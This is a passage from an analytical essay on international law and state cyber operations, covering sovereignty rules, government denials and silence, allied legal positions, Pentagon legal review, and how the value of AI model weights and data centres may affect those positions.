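China denied responsibility for the theft of the American personnel records. Britain and the United States said that Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into many organisations through the software supplier SolarWinds, which Russia denied. Kurosaki argues that such denials leave a sovereignty rule intact, whereas claiming that the conduct was lawful would weaken it.

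A government that denies entering a network expresses no view on whether states may enter networks, so other governments have no new legal belief to accept or reject. If it admitted the entry and claimed a right to it, it would supply both the practice and the legal belief that customary international law requires. If enough other governments accepted the claim, the rule would narrow or disappear.

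A denial does not strengthen the rule either, because a government can dispute the facts without accepting the rule. It may only want to avoid embarrassment or retaliation.

On this reasoning, Ney's speech probably did more harm to the case for pure sovereignty than any number of intrusions that states deny carrying out. He made a public claim of right on the Pentagon's behalf by saying that "defend forward" complied with international law, but he did not tie the claim to a particular operation. Other governments therefore had nothing specific to protest against, which limits how much anyone can infer from their failure to protest.

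### Tradition, alliances and belief

Legal tradition, rather than GCHQ's operations, might explain the British position. Britain generally asks for clear proof of new obligations, and it rejected a binding duty of due diligence on the same ground. But Canada and New Zealand have similar legal traditions and accept a sovereignty rule. Britain was also less demanding about the rule on intervention, where it adopted a wide reading of coercion that protects its power supply, hospitals and elections. It seems to require less proof for rules that serve its interests.

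Alliances probably influence legal positions too. None of the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, has said that entering a foreign network is enough to violate sovereignty. A member that said so would be condemning how its partners gather intelligence that it uses itself. The five also coordinate operations, so it is hard to separate loyalty to allies from each government's own operational interest. The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* gives an example from February 2025, when Australia took offensive action against Zservers, a Russian company that had hosted stolen medical insurance data. The action prepared the way for sanctions by Australia, Britain and the United States. But alliances alone can't explain the positions, since France and the Netherlands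 are also close allies of Britain and disagree with it.

Lahmann thinks a change in ideology helps to explain why the Pentagon moved away from its 1999 view. In his account, American officials came to see the internet as a single open space through which trade and liberal ideas should flow freely. The United States and Britain also had unusually good access to the cables and companies that carried the world's data, which the NSA called a "home-field advantage". After the attacks of September 2001, American policy increasingly treated a state's sovereignty as depending on its ability to control threats from its territory. On that view, sovereignty would place few limits on what other states do in a country's networks, because no state fully controls its own.

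The timing fits, and Corn and Taylor did rely on the example of terrorists using servers in many countries. But Ney accepted that states have sovereignty over the infrastructure in their territory, so official American statements do not go as far as the outlook Lahmann describes. The ideology is also hard to separate from self-interest, because the same access that made the internet look like an open space made spying easy.

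Brazil, India and South Africa are outside the main camps. Devanny and Laudrain (2026) argue in *Cyber Statecraft and the Middle Ground* that domestic politics, geopolitical setting, relative power and leaders' ideas about their country's role best explain how these states act. Brazil's position suggests that a state's own experience also matters. In 2021 it stated that intercepting another state's telecommunications is wrongful, eight years after the press reported, from leaked documents, that the NSA had spied on its president.

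Government lawyers may also believe the positions they take. Those beliefs can still serve the state's interests, because lawyers who spend their careers advising operators may come to find permissive arguments more convincing. Knowing whether a government would keep its position after it became inconvenient would be more informative than knowing whether its lawyers are sincere.

### Saying nothing

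A vague legal position can serve a government's cyber operators as well as a permissive one does. The United States and Israel have avoided saying when, if ever, an operation violates sovereignty, so they can condemn attacks on their own networks without restricting what their agencies do abroad. The Strategist suggests that Australia has reasons to say little about its offensive doctrine, because a public statement could expose legal uncertainty and reduce its allies' flexibility.

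Sander (2019) found that states' silences about cyber law differ in target, scope and rationale according to the threat. A government may lack lawyers, fear retaliation or want to hide what it knows about an intruder. *State silence and the international law of cyberspace* (Sander and Hollis, 2025) still describes significant silence among states that regularly take part in governing cyberspace.

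Silence also affects the law, whatever the motive. Ney argued that many states' silence about "countless publicly known cyber intrusions" made it impossible to conclude that they agreed on a ban covering all of them. He did not say that the victims had accepted the intrusions as lawful, a claim that would need stronger evidence. But a victim that keeps quiet to protect its own freedom to spy helps the Pentagon argue that no ban exists. More governments have published positions since 2020, so his argument is now weaker against the existence of a rule than against a ban on every intrusion.

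Victims often name the attacker but not the rule it broke. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf*, Efrony and Shany (2018) examined eleven cyber operations carried out after the first Tallinn Manual was published in 2013. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and that states showed uneven interest in making the law more certain. They thought a growing need for coordinated responses might make governments more favourable to the rules.

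That expectation has come only partly true. Many more governments now endorse a sovereignty rule in their position papers, and allies often blame attackers and impose sanctions together. But Goldsmith and Loomis, who counted attacks up to 2020, found no victim that clearly accused its attacker of breaking such a rule. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), which takes Iran's 2022 attack on Albania as its main example, argues that repeated public accusations can develop into a common practice that signals dissatisfaction with certain conduct. Dissatisfaction is weaker than a legal complaint, however. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, but a state may do that without showing that anyone broke the law.

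Some governments also try to keep legal questions off the agenda. Kurosaki reports that the United States opposed a separate group on international law within the Global Mechanism. According to RUSI, UN negotiators routinely leave out espionage because the major cyber powers don't want to discuss it. When Russia and China resisted references to the law of armed conflict, some Western governments did not mind the deadlock because it left them free to act. Governments that publicly disagree about sovereignty can therefore share an interest in leaving the law unclear.

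Legal uncertainty also helps a state's adversaries, which was one theme of US Cyber Command's 2021 legal conference, according to The CyberWire's *Legal ambiguity, the Gray Zone, and cyber deterrence* (2021). The United States could reduce that uncertainty by saying when it thinks an operation violates sovereignty, but it would then have to apply the same test to Cyber Command's own operations.

### Do positions restrain the people who carry out operations?

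Ney described how Pentagon lawyers review a proposed operation. They ask what it is meant to achieve, where the target is, how the operators will get in, what will happen to the system and which civilians or public services might suffer. After checking that American law authorises the operation, they consider whether it would amount to a use of force or prohibited intervention. They also take sovereignty "into account", but do not treat every infringement of it as a breach of international law. An operation that resembles espionage is easier to approve, so copying a rival's model weights would probably pass more easily than erasing them.

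Other governments' positions have some influence on the review. Ney said that because states disagree about what counts as intervention, lawyers must "tread carefully" even if only a few states have publicly called the proposed conduct unlawful. A foreign ministry that publishes a list of protected sectors may therefore make an American operation against one of them harder to approve. Ney's statement is one of the few public indications that position papers affect operational decisions, but it comes from the department whose conduct is in question, and he gave no example of an operation that lawyers had stopped or changed.

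The American cyber strategy of March 2026 is more openly aggressive than earlier ones. According to The Strategist, it commits the government to using its "full suite" of cyber operations, including offensive ones, to stop adversaries before they get into American networks. It also includes "unleashing the private sector" to identify and disrupt hostile networks. The Strategist considers this openness newer than the operations themselves, since Cyber Command has worked on a similar basis since 2018.

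*Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States* (Pawlak and Painter, 2026) finds American legal positions largely consistent with those from before 2025. Painter formerly coordinated cyber policy at the State Department. The United States could adopt a more aggressive strategy without revising its view of the law, perhaps because that view was already loose enough to allow it. This suggests that the legal position does little to restrain general strategy, although the review process may still affect individual operations.

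Pawlak and Painter also mention American use of offensive cyber capabilities in Venezuela and Iran, which they think may make it harder for the United States to present itself as a champion of international law. They do not say what the operations did. Judging whether the operations were legal would require knowing their targets and effects, whether an armed conflict had begun, and what justification the government relied on. If the operations in Iran were part of the war there, the law of targeting governed them, and the American view of peacetime sovereignty had little bearing on their legality.

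Secrecy is a more general problem because an operation that lawyers reject normally leaves no public trace, so outsiders see some of the operations that went ahead and none of those that did not. MacColl and colleagues acknowledge that there is almost no primary evidence of either for Britain. Similarly, interface's *Cyber Red Flags* says it is unclear how far states with advanced offensive programmes try to comply with international law. Public sources rarely show whether restraint comes from law, technical difficulty or fear of retaliation.

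### When the attacker has more to lose

AI may show whether governments keep their legal views when their interests change. The United States and Britain have kept the rules loose, but they now own AI models and computing facilities that other states would like to copy or damage.

Kurosaki lists several official acts that reflect the value of these assets. The United States briefly controlled exports of advanced model weights, with a presumption that officials would refuse licences for most destinations, until it rescinded the rule in May 2025. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative on technology supply chains. Its declaration, which now has 24 signatories including Britain, Japan and Australia, commits them to protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". An executive order of June 2026 directed federal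 agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems as critical national infrastructure. Britain had designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024.

Kurosaki interprets the American measures as implicit claims that stealing weights or poisoning training data is wrongful. The United States avoids saying so explicitly because that would require a firmer position on sovereignty. Kurosaki presents this as a tension between policy and law and does not argue that the United States must adopt pure sovereignty.

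The tension is real, but the measures imply less about the law than Kurosaki suggests. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and an order to defend AI systems sets priorities for agencies. Neither implies that a foreign spy breaks international law. The United States has guarded its nuclear weapon designs for decades and prosecuted people who passed them to other governments, while maintaining that international law does not prohibit espionage as such. A government can consistently punish people who steal its secrets and still hold that states may steal secrets from each other.

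A loose position, however, leaves the victim of a theft without a basis for countermeasures, and it may prevent allies from agreeing on how the law applies to the theft. If a foreign agency copied weights from a British company, the Pax Silica signatories could all call this "undue access", but Britain's view of sovereignty would give them no basis for calling it unlawful. In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that frontier AI would transform cyber attack and defence within "months, not years". According to Kurosaki, their statement did not mention the legal basis for responding to attacks on AI infrastructure.

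AI may not push these governments towards a stricter rule, because it also increases the value of what they might learn abroad. A government worried about a rival's progress will want to know how capable the rival's models are, what they are for and whether their developers can control them, and breaking into the developers' networks may be the best way to find out. Pure sovereignty would make those intrusions illegal too. Whether AI makes a stricter rule more attractive to the United States and Britain depends on whether they expect to lose more through intrusions than they gain, which may differ between the two. Britain has fewer leading AI developers to protect than the United States, but it also has less capacity to monitor foreign ones.

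Earlier experience also counts against a quick reversal. *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020) argued that states face a starker strategic choice about the direction of cyber law as they rely more on cyberspace for essential functions. By then, the United States and Britain already depended heavily on computers, and both had suffered serious intrusions. They have become more dependent since, but Britain has kept its view of sovereignty and the United States still avoids stating a clear one.

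### Sanctions, indictments and secrecy

Both governments can respond to the theft of a model in other ways. The United States has brought criminal charges against state-linked hackers since 2014, when it indicted officers of China's People's Liberation Army, and has also imposed sanctions. Neither response requires showing that another state broke international law, so each ally can act under its own legislation without first settling the dispute over sovereignty.

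Kurosaki objects that sanctions and indictments punish only after the fact. That is true, but a legal claim also comes after the theft, and it is hard to verify that stolen weights have been deleted under legal pressure. His stronger objection is that governments imposing sanctions in parallel have not jointly determined that the intrusion was unlawful, which they would need to do to justify a collective response that went beyond retorsion.

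Keeping a theft secret may be more valuable than any of these responses. A government that publicly accuses another of copying model weights reveals that the theft succeeded, and it may have to disclose how it knows. The company may not want its customers and investors to find out. Better security might prevent the theft. If it doesn't, a government that denies the sovereignty rule already considers itself free to disrupt the thief's computers, as long as it avoids prohibited intervention and the use of force. That freedom may be worth more than the right to complain for a state with Cyber Command's capabilities, but it is worth much less to a state with valuable models and few cyber operators.

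The United States has also tried to protect its companies without restricting ordinary spying. In 2015 it and China promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. G20 leaders endorsed the idea. The promise still allowed spying for national security, so the United States gained some protection without accepting a general sovereignty rule.

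According to RUSI, the agreement collapsed within months as Chinese state and private organisations resumed commercial spying. One cause was a disagreement about what national security covered. China argued that national security justified stealing purely commercial technology to build up the country's technological base. The same dispute would be even harder to avoid with model weights, because they are a company's most valuable trade secret and the American government that tried to control their export also considered them a matter of national security.
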